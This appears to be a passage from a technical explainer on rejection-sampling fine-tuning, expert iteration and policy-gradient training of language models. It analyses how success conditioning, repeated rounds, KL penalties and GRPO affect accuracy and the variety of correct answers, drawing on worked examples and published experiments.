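Removing exact duplicates flattens the distribution. An output with base probability b appears at least once among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − b)^n. This is close to nb for rare outputs, which therefore keep their relative proportions, and close to 1 for common outputs, which therefore get roughly equal weight. In the five-output example, 100 samples almost certainly include all three correct outputs, so removing duplicates changes the target from (0.20, 0.44, 0.36) to one-third each. The shape divergence is only about 0.05 nats here, and probably smaller for long reasoning texts,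 which seldom repeat word for word.

Yuan and colleagues' rule of keeping one solution per list of equations goes much further. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the average number of correct solutions per question from 53.3 to 5.25. A method the model used in 50 correct solutions counted no more than one it used once. When several solutions shared a list of equations, they also favoured the one whose wording differed most from that of the other selected solutions. In a comparison on four models, keeping the duplicates changed accuracy by about two percentage points or less, although it considerably changed the proportions of solution methods.

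When a cap on the number of successful attempts kept per question selects them by content, it shifts the target towards the kind of attempt it favours. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes training language-model agents to answer questions about weather and write reports, keeping at most two successful attempts per question. Attempts with fewer execution errors are kept first, with ties broken by fewer turns and then by shorter responses. Under this rule, sampling more attempts per question makes the training set consist more of unusually clean and short ones.

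A sampling temperature below 1 sharpens the target in RFT, as it does in best-of-n, but RFT also trains the change into the network. In the five-output example, a temperature of 0.7 on complete outputs raises the ratio of the second output's probability to the first's from 2.2 to 3.1, and the network learns this new ratio. Sampling from the trained network at 0.7 then raises the ratio to 5.0. Yuan and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 1 for the 33-billion-parameter model increased the number of distinct equation lists from 2.78 to 4.77 and lowered the number of correct solutions from 88.7 to 82.4. The reranking recipe uses a temperature of 1 but draws each token only from the most likely ones that together hold 95% of the probability, so correct outputs that need a less likely token can never enter its training set.

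Samples can also come from humans or another model instead of the base policy. About 7,400 of the 47,000 examples in Yuan and colleagues' main training sets were human solutions. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses the name RFT for a procedure in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the solutions. The target is then the teacher conditioned on success, which may produce solutions that the trained model would almost never have produced.

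### Forecasting success token by token

Even with a large, unedited training set, the network has to express p* as next-token probabilities. In Russo's formula, introduced earlier, each of these is the base probability times Q/V, where V is the base policy's chance of success from the text so far and Q is its chance after adding the token.

The earlier example had four equally likely two-token strings, of which 00, 10 and 11 are acceptable, so V is 3/4 at the start. Adding 0 gives Q = 1/2, because only one of the two continuations is acceptable, and adding 1 gives Q = 1. The base policy picks each token half the time, while p* picks 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3.

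RFT trains the network on successful outputs, in which some tokens occur more often than the base policy would produce them, without giving it Q or V. To match p*, the network has to learn which features of a prompt and a partial text predict success, so its token probabilities must contain an implicit forecast of whether the base policy will succeed. The base policy's chance of success with an approach may not reflect the approach's merits. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to begin a proof in an elegant way or a clumsy way, but completes the proof correctly 10% of the time after the elegant beginning and 60% of the time after the clumsy one. Then p* begins the elegant way only one time in seven.

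Russo proved a limit on how much leakage a poor forecast can leave. The limit depends on Δ, the network's average loss on successful outputs minus that of p*. For a single prompt, the network's success rate is at most √(Δ/2) below that of p*. Splitting Δ, which is the forward KL, into leakage and shape divergence gives a tighter limit. The leakage term, −log(1 − leakage), can't exceed Δ, so leakage is at most 1 − exp(−Δ). At Δ = 0.1 nats, the first limit is 22% and the second is 9.5%.

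Small errors add up over a long output. An average excess loss of 0.001 nats per token gives Δ = 1 over 1,000 tokens, which allows leakage of up to 63%.

An error can also leave the network with a partial text that it has had little or no training in continuing. Russo shows that conditioning on success multiplies the frequency of each partial text by its chance of success, V, divided by the pass rate. Partial texts with little chance of success are therefore rare in the training set, and those with no chance are absent.

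For some tasks, the forecast is inherently hard to compute. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) finds that computing the exact normalizing constant of a conditioned language model is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula), even when the condition only specifies how a text of fixed length must end. This is a worst-case result, and many practical tasks may have good shortcuts. But no efficient method can calculate V exactly in every case unless problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable turn out to be easy.

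### Coverage at the price of leakage

When a network can't represent p*, the forward KL determines which errors it makes. Consider a model of the two-token strings that has to choose the second token without knowing the first. It can't produce 00, 10 and 11 equally often while avoiding 01. Minimizing forward KL makes each token as frequent as it is under p*, so the first token is 1 two-thirds of the time and the second is 1 one-third of the time. The resulting probabilities are:

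| String | Accepted? | Base policy | p* | Best forward-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 10 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 11 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 01 | No | 1/4 | 0 | 1/9 |

The fitted model can still produce all three acceptable strings, and its leakage is 11%, down from 25% under the base policy. The same model could avoid leakage by always starting with 1, but it would then never produce 00, and its forward KL would be infinite. That policy would still have a lower reverse KL than the fitted one.

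The asymmetry arises because RFT evaluates the network only on accepted outputs. The loss can grow without limit as the network's probability for a correct output approaches zero. Putting probability on rejected outputs raises the loss only by taking probability away from accepted ones. If the network puts 10% of its probability on rejected outputs, the loss rises by 0.105 nats, however bad those outputs are.

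Some leakage would remain even if the network could represent p* almost perfectly. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that standard fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so a model trained on texts without a forbidden word can still write it. Blocking the word during generation prevents this but gives a distribution other than p*, as does the token-by-token rejection described earlier.

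Kruszewski and colleagues tested forward KL on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. Their method was not RFT, because they sampled from the current model, weighted the samples to imitate draws from p*, and capped the weights. On 200 held-out theorems, average pass@1 rose from 55.3% to 61.8%, so 38% of the model's proofs still failed. Pass@256 rose from 86.5% to 88.0%, so the model kept its coverage.

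### RFT in current training pipelines

Russo describes rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning as a core component of post-training, and cites Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. Recent technical reports often describe combining it with RL.

The first training stage of *Zephyrus-R1* uses RFT, RL, or RFT followed by RL. The developers applied nearly the same selection rules to models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, but for the larger model they also preferred attempts that finished without a forced final turn. Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model fully solved its task and used the required tool in 31.7% of attempts, and the larger one did so in 55.0%, so the developers had more successes to choose from with the larger model.

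*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists action sequences validated by execution among the fine-tuning data for a coding model. This is strictly RFT only if the model being trained also produced the sequences. For open-ended requests, the developers sample candidate responses from their strongest in-house models and rank them, so the fine-tuning target is not the trained model's own p*.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) gives a more detailed account, for a model that interprets images and plans physical actions. The developers place RFT between two stages of RL. After the first stage, they draw four reasoning texts per query from the RL-trained policy and apply three filters. The answer must score above a threshold, a language model must judge the reasoning sound, and the selection favours queries on which the retained samples agree. They keep about a million examples. The agreement filter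 makes lucky guesses less common, but it probably also shifts the training set further towards easy queries, on which correct samples agree most often.

The developers then returned to the pretrained checkpoint and trained it on these examples and on data that contained only direct answers. They restarted because training the RL policy further would have preserved its narrow distribution. Restarting can solve only part of that problem, since the examples come from the RL policy. A network that fitted them exactly would reproduce the policy's filtered successes, including any lack of variety. The developers ran this cycle of sampling and retraining once and found that sufficient.

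## Repeated rounds: STaR, expert iteration and the approach to policy gradients

After one round of RFT, a network still produces some rejected outputs, and some prompts have supplied no training examples. Developers often repeat the round, sampling from the trained network. This loop is usually called expert iteration, a name that comes from research on board games, where a search algorithm supplied the training data.

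### Tree search as the expert

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns from a slow expert, a tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations before choosing a move. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, and the expert searches from each of them. A new apprentice then trains to predict what share of the simulations went to each move. The next search uses this apprentice to decide which moves to explore first, so the expert improves too.

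In this loop, every position enters the training set without filtering, and the improvement comes from the search. The search tries every move from the current position at least once, so it can find a strong move that the apprentice would almost never play. Filtering can find such a move only if the apprentice happens to sample it.

The basic version reinitializes the network's weights each round and trains only on new data. An online version that also reuses data from earlier rounds learned considerably faster.

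Language-model researchers kept the loop but replaced the search with sampling. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) drew 96 solutions per question from the current network at temperature 1, then removed the wrong ones and the duplicates. Except that duplicates are removed, the expert is the current network conditioned on success.

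### STaR and the answer as a hint

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had earlier applied the loop to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). They showed the model a few worked examples and had it write a rationale (a step-by-step argument) and an answer for each training problem. They kept the rationales that led to correct answers and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next set of rationales, and they repeated the loop until accuracy stopped rising.

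STaR generates only one rationale per problem, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This can produce a very different training set from sampling p*. In Dymetman's five-output example, the two most likely outputs are wrong, so STaR would get no training example from that prompt, although half of all random samples would pass. If the most likely output is correct, the training set contains only that output for the prompt.

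Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, which made the trained models worse. They found that more of the correct answers then came from faulty reasoning. Their filter checks only the final answer, and one of their datasets, CommonsenseQA, has five-option multiple-choice questions. If a model reasons soundly in 30% of its samples and guesses at random in the rest, 32% of its accepted samples are lucky guesses, and exact samples from p* would contain lucky guesses too.

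Greedy decoding on its own gives no training signal on problems that the model gets wrong. For these problems, STaR adds a step called rationalization. For example, if the model incorrectly answers a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, STaR gives it the question again with "grocery cart" marked as the correct option, and the model writes a rationale for that answer. If the rationale ends in the right answer, STaR adds it to the training set with the hint deleted from the prompt.

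Rationalization need not sample from p*, the distribution of the model's unaided rationales given that the answer is right, although Zelikman and colleagues describe it as conditioning on the answer. The hint changes the prompt, and the model's response to the new prompt need not follow Bayes' rule. Suppose that, without a hint, the model derives the correct answer 9% of the time and asserts it without a real argument 1% of the time. Then 90% of p* consists of derivations. With the hint, the model might write a derivation 30% of the time and a bare assertion 60% of the time, so only a third of the rationales left after filtering would be derivations.

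Weighting each rationale by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint would restore the original proportions. The STaR paper notes that rationalization resembles this kind of weighted estimate, with samples drawn from the hinted model, but STaR uses no weights. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that in preliminary experiments with another method, rationalization greatly increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

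How much the hints distort the training set depends on how often the model needs them. On CommonsenseQA, the final training set covered 78.2% of the problems with unaided rationales and another 8.5% with hinted ones. On GSM8K, hints added only 0.5% of the problems. Hints had a larger effect on how the model learned addition. With them, it learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, whereas without them it generally did poorly on sums of n-digit numbers until it did well on sums with one digit fewer.

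### ReST-EM and RAFT

Singh and colleagues' own method, ReST-EM, is closer to repeated RFT. In each round they sampled 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem, or 64 to each programming problem, at temperature 0.7, choosing each token from the 40 most likely. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned Google's pretrained PaLM 2 model on them.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. The expectation step conditions the current policy on success, and the maximization step fits the network to the result. In the ideal case, a better fit guarantees a higher pass rate. For a single prompt, the forward KL from the conditioned policy to the current one is −log Z, where Z is now the current pass rate. If the new network has a lower forward KL than that, its pass rate must be higher than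 Z, because its leakage term, −log π(accepted), can't exceed its forward KL.

The guarantee for the average over prompts depends on how the prompts are weighted. If all prompts have equal weight, the average log pass rate can't fall. If every accepted sample stays in the training set, so that prompts are weighted by their pass rates, the average pass rate can't fall. Both results apply only to the training prompts, and they assume unlimited samples and a new network that fits those samples at least as well as the old one did. On the programming problems, Singh and colleagues saw training performance rise in the second round while test performance fell.

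*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses smaller rounds and a graded reward. Each round takes a batch of prompts, draws K responses to each, keeps the highest-scoring one, and continues training the current network on the responses kept. Dong and colleagues point out that sampling and training happen separately, so a developer can load one model at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four in memory.

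Dong and colleagues interpret RAFT as repeatedly learning the best-of-K policy. If each round did this exactly, two rounds would match best-of-K², because each of the K outputs compared in the second round would already be the best of K. Five rounds with K = 4 would match best-of-1,024. With a graded reward, the network would concentrate on higher-scoring outputs with each round. With a pass/fail verifier, each round would raise the leakage to the power K and leave the relative probabilities of accepted outputs unchanged. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, leakage would fall from 99% to 0.003% in five rounds. In practice, four samples from such a prompt include a success only 4% of the time, so most of the progress on it would have to come from training on similar prompts.

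| Method | Samples in each round | Training data | Training starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration in Hex | Positions from self-play, each with a tree search | All positions | Reinitialized weights |
| STaR | One greedy rationale per problem, plus a hinted one after a failure | Rationales with correct answers | Pretrained model |
| Expert iteration by sampling (Havrilla) | 96 per question | Correct solutions without duplicates, including earlier rounds | Pretrained model |
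| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 per problem | Up to ten correct solutions per problem | Pretrained model |
| RAFT | K per prompt | The highest-scoring response | Current network |

Havrilla and colleagues say that restarting from the pretrained model is crucial for the best performance. Singh and colleagues found that restarting made little difference on the programming problems used in training but gave much better results on a different set.

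### A second exact round changes nothing

Suppose that one round of training reached p* exactly. Every sample from p* passes, so its pass rate is 1, and conditioning it on success gives

p*(y|x) v(y) / 1 = p*(y|x).

Conditioning twice on a fixed pass/fail verdict therefore has the same effect as conditioning once. The target also stays the same if the trained network still produces some rejected outputs, as long as it keeps the accepted ones in the right proportions, because the filter removes the rejected outputs and leaves p* again. A second round can then make rejected outputs rarer without changing the target.

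Errors in the proportions of correct answers carry over from one round to the next. The second round trains the network toward π_A, the policy from the first round restricted to accepted outputs, and the base policy no longer appears in the loss. If the first round made one correct answer too common, the second round trains the network to keep it too common. Restarting from the pretrained weights doesn't prevent this, because the samples still come from the previous network.

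Exact conditioning would not change the proportions, so any change in them after the first round comes from sampling error, fitting error or edits to the samples.

Sampling error accumulates even if the network fits its data perfectly. Suppose each round draws ten accepted samples for a prompt and the network learns their exact frequencies. No answer is favoured on average, but an answer missing from one round's samples can never return. This is the same process as genetic drift in a small population. The chance that two accepted samples differ shrinks by a tenth per round on average. In the five-output example, it falls from 64% to about 22% after ten rounds.

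Fitting error can shift the proportions of different kinds of solution in the same direction every round. In the earlier example, the base policy begins half its proofs elegantly and half clumsily, and it correctly completes 10% of the elegant beginnings and 60% of the clumsy ones. Under p*, one proof in seven begins elegantly, and every proof is correct. Now suppose the network learns how often to begin each way but gets no better at completing the proofs. One in seven of its samples begins elegantly, but these still fail more often, so only one in 37 of its accepted proofs begins elegantly. The network is trained on those accepted proofs in the next round. If it still gets no better at completing proofs, each further round divides the odds of an elegant beginning by six.

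Edits compound in the same way. If temperature applied to complete outputs, three rounds at 0.7 would raise the ratio between the second and first outputs in the five-output example from 2.2 to about 10. Zelikman and colleagues observed that rationales became less like the initial worked examples in later rounds, and that keeping those examples in the sampling prompt greatly reduced this drift.

Repeated rounds can still help, because a network that has learned from easier prompts may solve some that the base policy never solved, as happened with longer sums in STaR. Singh and colleagues compared three rounds with a single round that used three times as many samples per problem. Accuracy on the mathematics test was 41.9% after three rounds and 40.3% after the single round, which drew all its samples from the base model and so couldn't benefit from earlier training. However, on a prompt first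 solved in a later round, the target is the newer network conditioned on success, whose proportions may differ from those of the base policy's p*.

### Random environments and Russo's theorem

In an environment with random events, conditioning on success a second time can change the policy further, because an agent can imitate successful actions but not the luck that helped them succeed. Russo's analysis covers this case as well as text generation.

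As before, conditioning on success multiplies the probability of each action a by Q(a)/V, the chance of success after taking a divided by the chance before. Russo defines action-influence as the variance of Q(a)/V when the policy chooses a. It is zero when all actions are equally likely to lead to success, or when the policy always takes the same action.

Russo proved that three quantities are equal at every point:

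- the relative improvement, which is the expected value of Q under the new policy, divided by V, minus 1;
- the size of the policy change, measured by chi-squared divergence;
- the action-influence.

The conditioned policy also solves a trust-region problem, since no policy within the same chi-squared distance of the old policy has a larger first-order gain. To prove this for a single choice, let w(a) be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. Both w and Q/V average 1 under the old policy, so the relative improvement is their covariance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this covariance can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The variance of w is the chi-squared divergence, and the variance of Q/V is the action-influence. If the divergence is at most the action-influence, so is the relative improvement, and setting w = Q/V reaches this limit.

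For a sequence of choices, Russo adds up the terms, weighting each situation by how often it occurs in successful attempts. The sum is a first-order estimate because it ignores how earlier changes affect which situations arise later. The actual relative increase in the chance of success from any point is at least as large as the action-influence at that point.

In the earlier bandit example, the two slot-machine arms pay out with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, so the action-influence is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001. After one round, the policy picks the better arm 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. This relative improvement equals the action-influence and is only 1% of the possible gain. The shift toward the better arm is hard to detect, because a training set would need about 40,000 successes before the expected shift was twice the sampling error.

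Each exact round multiplies the odds of picking the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 therefore takes log 99 / log 1.0202, or about 230 rounds.

Text generation with a fixed verifier differs from the bandit because improving later choices removes the difference in success rate between earlier ones. In the earlier example, where 00, 10 and 11 are acceptable, starting with 1 succeeds twice as often as starting with 0, which gives an action-influence of 1/9. After exact conditioning, the policy no longer follows 0 with 1, so both first tokens always lead to success. The action-influence is then zero, and further conditioning leaves the policy unchanged. The bandit's arms keep the same payout rates however often the policy changes. The network that never got better at completing its proofs behaved like the bandit because the success rates of its earlier choices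 also stayed fixed.

Text generation also behaves like the bandit when the checker gives inconsistent verdicts. If a language-model judge accepts one output 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, each exact round multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by 1.5. After ten rounds, those odds have grown by a factor of about 58, even if both outputs are correct.

### Convergence over many rounds

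Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning always converges. Brun and Sun's October 2026 theorem shows that it does in problems with finitely many states and actions, under two conditions. The initial policy must have some chance of earning reward from every nonterminal state. Every policy must also have a finite expected reward that the usual equations determine uniquely, which rules out endless loops that keep collecting reward.

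For problems with a single choice, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best reward grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε). The bound is larger when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. In the bandit, picking the better arm 99% of the time leaves the expected reward 0.0001 below the best. The bound guarantees this result after 461 rounds, about twice as many as it actually takes.

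For longer problems with discounting (where later rewards count for less), Brun and Sun proved a much weaker bound, proportional to 1/ε^p, where p is at least 1 and can be arbitrarily large, depending on the problem. They note that standard planning methods are much faster, but argue that the slow pace is useful because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour.

An earlier analysis of reward-weighted regression, which has equivalent updates, proved convergence under similar assumptions. Brun and Sun added an explicit count of the rounds. Their theorem assumes exact updates, so an action never disappears just because no successful sample contained it. This can happen in real rounds of RFT, which draw only a few dozen samples per prompt.

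### From filtering to the policy gradient

The loops described so far take many training steps between rounds of sampling. Shortening each round to a single step turns filtering into policy-gradient RL.

Let Z_π be the current network's pass rate on a prompt. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, its gradient with respect to the network's weights is

∇Z_π = Σ v(y) ∇π(y|x) = E[v(y) ∇ log π(y|x)], averaging over samples y from π.

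This is the policy gradient for a reward of 0 or 1, and REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, uses it to update the policy. The RFT update averages the same expression, v(y) ∇ log π(y|x), over samples from the policy that generated the training data. Immediately after sampling, that policy is the current network, so the two updates have the same expected value. Russo therefore describes REINFORCE as success conditioning with new samples after every step. Zelikman and colleagues noted the connection in 2022, observing that a zero reward discards a failed rationale just as their filter does.

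Dividing by the pass rate, as in the exact gradient of the forward KL, gives

∇Z_π / Z_π = ∇ log Z_π.

The gradient of the log pass rate is the average of ∇ log π over accepted samples only. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this identity and proposes following this gradient instead of the usual policy gradient. The two gradients point in the same direction on a single prompt but weight prompts differently. Keeping every accepted sample corresponds to maximizing the average pass rate, and giving each prompt equal weight to maximizing the average log pass rate.

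GRPO falls in between on hard prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that its objective is close to the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate. This follows from dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for large groups is √(Z(1 − Z)). The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies ∇Z_π:

| Pass rate | REINFORCE, or all accepted samples kept | Log pass rate | Log pass rate, estimated from 8 samples | GRPO, large groups |
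|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 7.7 | 10.1 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. GRPO gives the hardest prompt about three times the weight of the easiest, whereas the exact log pass rate gives it 90 times the weight.

The fourth column differs from the third because a prompt contributes nothing when all its samples fail. With n samples, averaging over the accepted ones gives an expected update of q ∇ log Z_π, where q is pass@n, as *ANCORA* (2026) also notes. The factor on ∇Z_π is therefore q/Z, which can never exceed n. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* derives the same result from the series

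∇ log Z_π = ∇pass@1 + ∇pass@2 / 2 + ∇pass@3 / 3 + …

Averaging over the accepted samples among n gives an unbiased estimate of the first n terms, while REINFORCE estimates only the first term, however many samples it uses. More samples reduce the noise in both updates, but in the normalized version they also bring the objective closer to the log pass rate.

### What still differs in practice

Training on a fixed set of samples and training on new samples at every step can give different results after many steps, even though their gradients are equal at the moment of sampling. While the data stay fixed, the old policy conditioned on success minimizes the RFT loss. If an accepted output becomes more probable than it is under that target, further training lowers its probability. With new samples at every step, the target changes with the network, so this correction doesn't occur.

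RL runs seldom take new samples at every step. In their PPO experiments, Havrilla and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 1,024 samples in groups of 256, or 16 updates per batch. ReST-EM samples far less often, with a whole fine-tuning run between rounds. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran RAFT with the same batch settings as GRPO, drawing four responses to each of 1,024 prompts before every round of updates, so the filtering and RL methods refreshed their data equally often.

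The methods also treat old samples differently. Policy-gradient methods weight each sample by an importance ratio, its probability under the current network divided by its probability when drawn, so that old samples still estimate the current gradient. RFT needs no ratio because its target is defined by the policy that produced the samples. Xiong and colleagues added token-level ratios and clipping, PPO's limit on step size, to RAFT. The combination improved on plain RAFT, but the ratios without clipping did worse, and they suspect that occasional ratios far from 1 were the cause.

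Filtering also differs from policy-gradient methods that subtract a baseline from the reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the network's own samples. With a finite group, however, the subtraction changes which samples the update acts on. If two of eight samples pass, filtering raises the probability of those two and does nothing directly to the other six. Subtracting the group mean gives the passing samples a weight of 0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also divides by the mean, which makes the weights 3 and −1.

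The effect of a baseline is clearest on prompts that the network already solves reliably. If all eight samples pass, filtering still trains on all of them and shifts the network slightly towards whichever answers it happened to draw, which is the sampling drift described above. Subtracting the group mean sets all eight weights to zero, so the prompt contributes no drift.

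## Where policy-gradient training settles among the correct answers

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes drift on prompts where every sample passes. On prompts where some samples fail, the update raises the probability of the passing ones, and on average it raises the likelier ones more. How this increase is divided among the correct answers determines whether the network ends up near p* or concentrates on a single correct answer.

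### Equal reward for every correct answer

Without a KL penalty, every distribution over accepted outputs earns a reward of 1, which Dymetman calls the degeneracy of REINFORCE with binary rewards. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, note that the gradient does not push the model from any of these distributions toward another. The distribution the model ends up with therefore depends on the path training takes.

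We can calculate the route exactly for a policy with one adjustable score θ(y) per output, where π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). Let V be the current pass rate. The policy gradient changes each score at the rate π(y)(v(y) − V). The log ratio of two outputs' probabilities is the difference between their scores, so for two accepted outputs

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V).

Training increases the probability ratio between a likelier correct output and a less likely one. In the five-output example, the first output starts at 0.10, the second at 0.22, and V is 0.5, so the log of the second output's probability relative to the first's initially grows at a rate of (0.22 − 0.10) × 0.5 = 0.06. To reach p*, both scores would have to rise equally, which would keep the ratio at 2.2.

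The factor 1 − V slows the drift as accuracy improves, but not soon enough to save the other answers. Let w(y) = exp(θ(y)) be an output's unnormalized weight. For every accepted output, 1/w falls at the same rate, (1 − V)/Σw. In the example these reciprocals start at 10, 4.55 and 5.56. The second output's reciprocal approaches zero while the other two are still at about 5.45 and 1.01, so only the second output's weight grows without limit. The scores keep a constant sum, which means the pass rate can approach 1 only if some accepted weight does grow without limit. Training therefore converges to a policy that always returns the second output. The steps along the way are:

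| Pass rate | Shares of the three correct outputs | Shape divergence | KL(π, base) | Least possible KL(π, base) at this pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20%, 44%, 36% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11%, 57%, 32% | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 4%, 79%, 17% | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 1%, 94%, 5% | 0.97 | 1.27 | 0.69 |

Most of the distortion comes after the policy reaches 90% accuracy. GRPO speeds up this stage by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups on a single prompt, this division only rescales each update, so the policy follows the same path but moves about ten times as fast at a pass rate of 0.99.

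Lochab and colleagues derive the drift for GRPO with finite groups. The expected change in the log ratio per update is the product of the learning rate, the group size K, the advantage of a correct sample, and π₁ − π₂. With an unnormalized advantage of 1 − V, this matches the formula above up to constants. Their "outputs" stand for clusters of solutions that share a strategy, which makes the analysis easier to apply to long texts.

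Finite groups also add noise. In a toy environment with three correct outputs that started with equal probabilities, GRPO still collapsed onto whichever one happened to get ahead. Once an answer's probability is well below 1/K, where K is the group size, it rarely appears in a group and so has little chance to recover.

A language model has no separate score for each output, so an update that raises the probability of one proof also raises that of similar ones. The formula therefore describes a tendency, and measuring its rate in a real network requires experiments.

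### Why a small KL penalty does not restore the proportions

A KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of p_β, which keeps the base policy's proportions. But a network can reach p_β only if it can represent it, and Dymetman argues that networks usually can't. Training then has to choose among imperfect policies, and it compares any two of them by

J(π′) − J(π) = (difference in pass rate) − β × (difference in KL from base).

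As β shrinks, any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs any difference in shape. The lopsided policy passes 98% of the time and the spilled one 93%, so the lopsided policy overtakes the spilled one once β is below about 0.064. It does so even though its total variation distance from p* is 0.54, compared with only 0.07 for the spilled policy.

With p* itself as the target, reverse KL is infinite for both candidates, so it can't be used to rank them. With p_β as the target and a very small β, reverse KL is finite but depends almost entirely on leakage.

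Dymetman demonstrates the effect with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match, and the base policy passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. Its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first, so it can't represent p*. With only 27 possible sequences, Dymetman could compute every gradient exactly.

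At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which a bigram model can produce by copying the previous token. The other six valid sequences have about 49% of the probability under p*. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% on 000 alone. As β decreased further, its total variation distance from p* settled near 0.67, although a bigram model can get within about 0.37 of p*.

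By contrast, the bigram model with the lowest forward KL from p* keeps its coverage but passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base policy. When a network is this limited, minimizing KL in either direction does not give a policy that is both accurate and varied.

Limited capacity explains only part of the collapse. Gradient ascent may also fail to reach the optimum of the penalized objective, even when that optimum is the right one. Dymetman also trained a model that can look back two tokens and so can represent p* exactly. It still collapsed when training started from the base policy with a small β, because early updates towards accuracy moved it close to a single answer. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

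### From forward to reverse KL on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the choice of divergence on a real language model. They used the α-divergences, a family that joins the two directions of KL:

D_α(π, p*) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α p*(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)].

As α goes to 0, this becomes the forward KL, KL(p*, π), and as α goes to 1 it becomes the reverse KL, KL(π, p*). With π(accepted) for the accepted share and π_A for the policy restricted to accepted outputs, it splits into leakage and shape:

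D_α(π, p*) = [1 − π(accepted)^α] / [α(1 − α)] + π(accepted)^α D_α(π_A, p*).

For Dymetman's two candidates, the spilled policy has the lower divergence until α reaches about 0.92, and the lopsided policy has the lower divergence above that. Accuracy therefore outweighs shape only when α is fairly close to the reverse-KL end.

Their training method, α-DPG, samples from the current policy and gives each accepted output a reward of (p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10. Rejected outputs get −1. It then subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. If the current policy is the lopsided one, the ratio p*/π is 8.8 for the neglected second output and 0.41 for the overused third one. At α = 0 the method uses these ratios as they are, which strongly favours the second output. At α = 0.9 they become 1.24 and 0.91. At α = 0.999 both are almost 1, so the method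 is nearly REINFORCE, which rewards all correct outputs equally.

The α = 0 version is the forward-KL method described earlier. Kruszewski and colleagues did not run RFT, and this version is the closest substitute for it.

The Lean experiments started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT and used about 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook collection, 200 of them for testing. Training lasted 200 steps for every method, with 512 proofs per step. Most methods, including α-DPG, drew four proofs per problem, and α-DPG estimated the pass rate Z from the same four. Estimating Z in advance from 128 samples from the base model gave no clear improvement.

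The comparison includes four REINFORCE-style methods, RLOO, ReMax, GPG and GRPO without division by the standard deviation. It also includes two methods designed to protect variety: pass@k training, which optimizes the chance that a group contains a success, and the bonus for unlikely proofs from *Rewarding the Unlikely*. The last column gives the entropy of the model's choice of tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof.

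| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Tactic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 2.81 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 2.84 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 2.67 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 2.64 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 2.65 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 2.62 |
| α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 2.52 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 2.34 |
| GRPO with bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 2.13 |
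| α = 0.95 | 68.6 | 84.5 | 2.14 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 | 1.86 |
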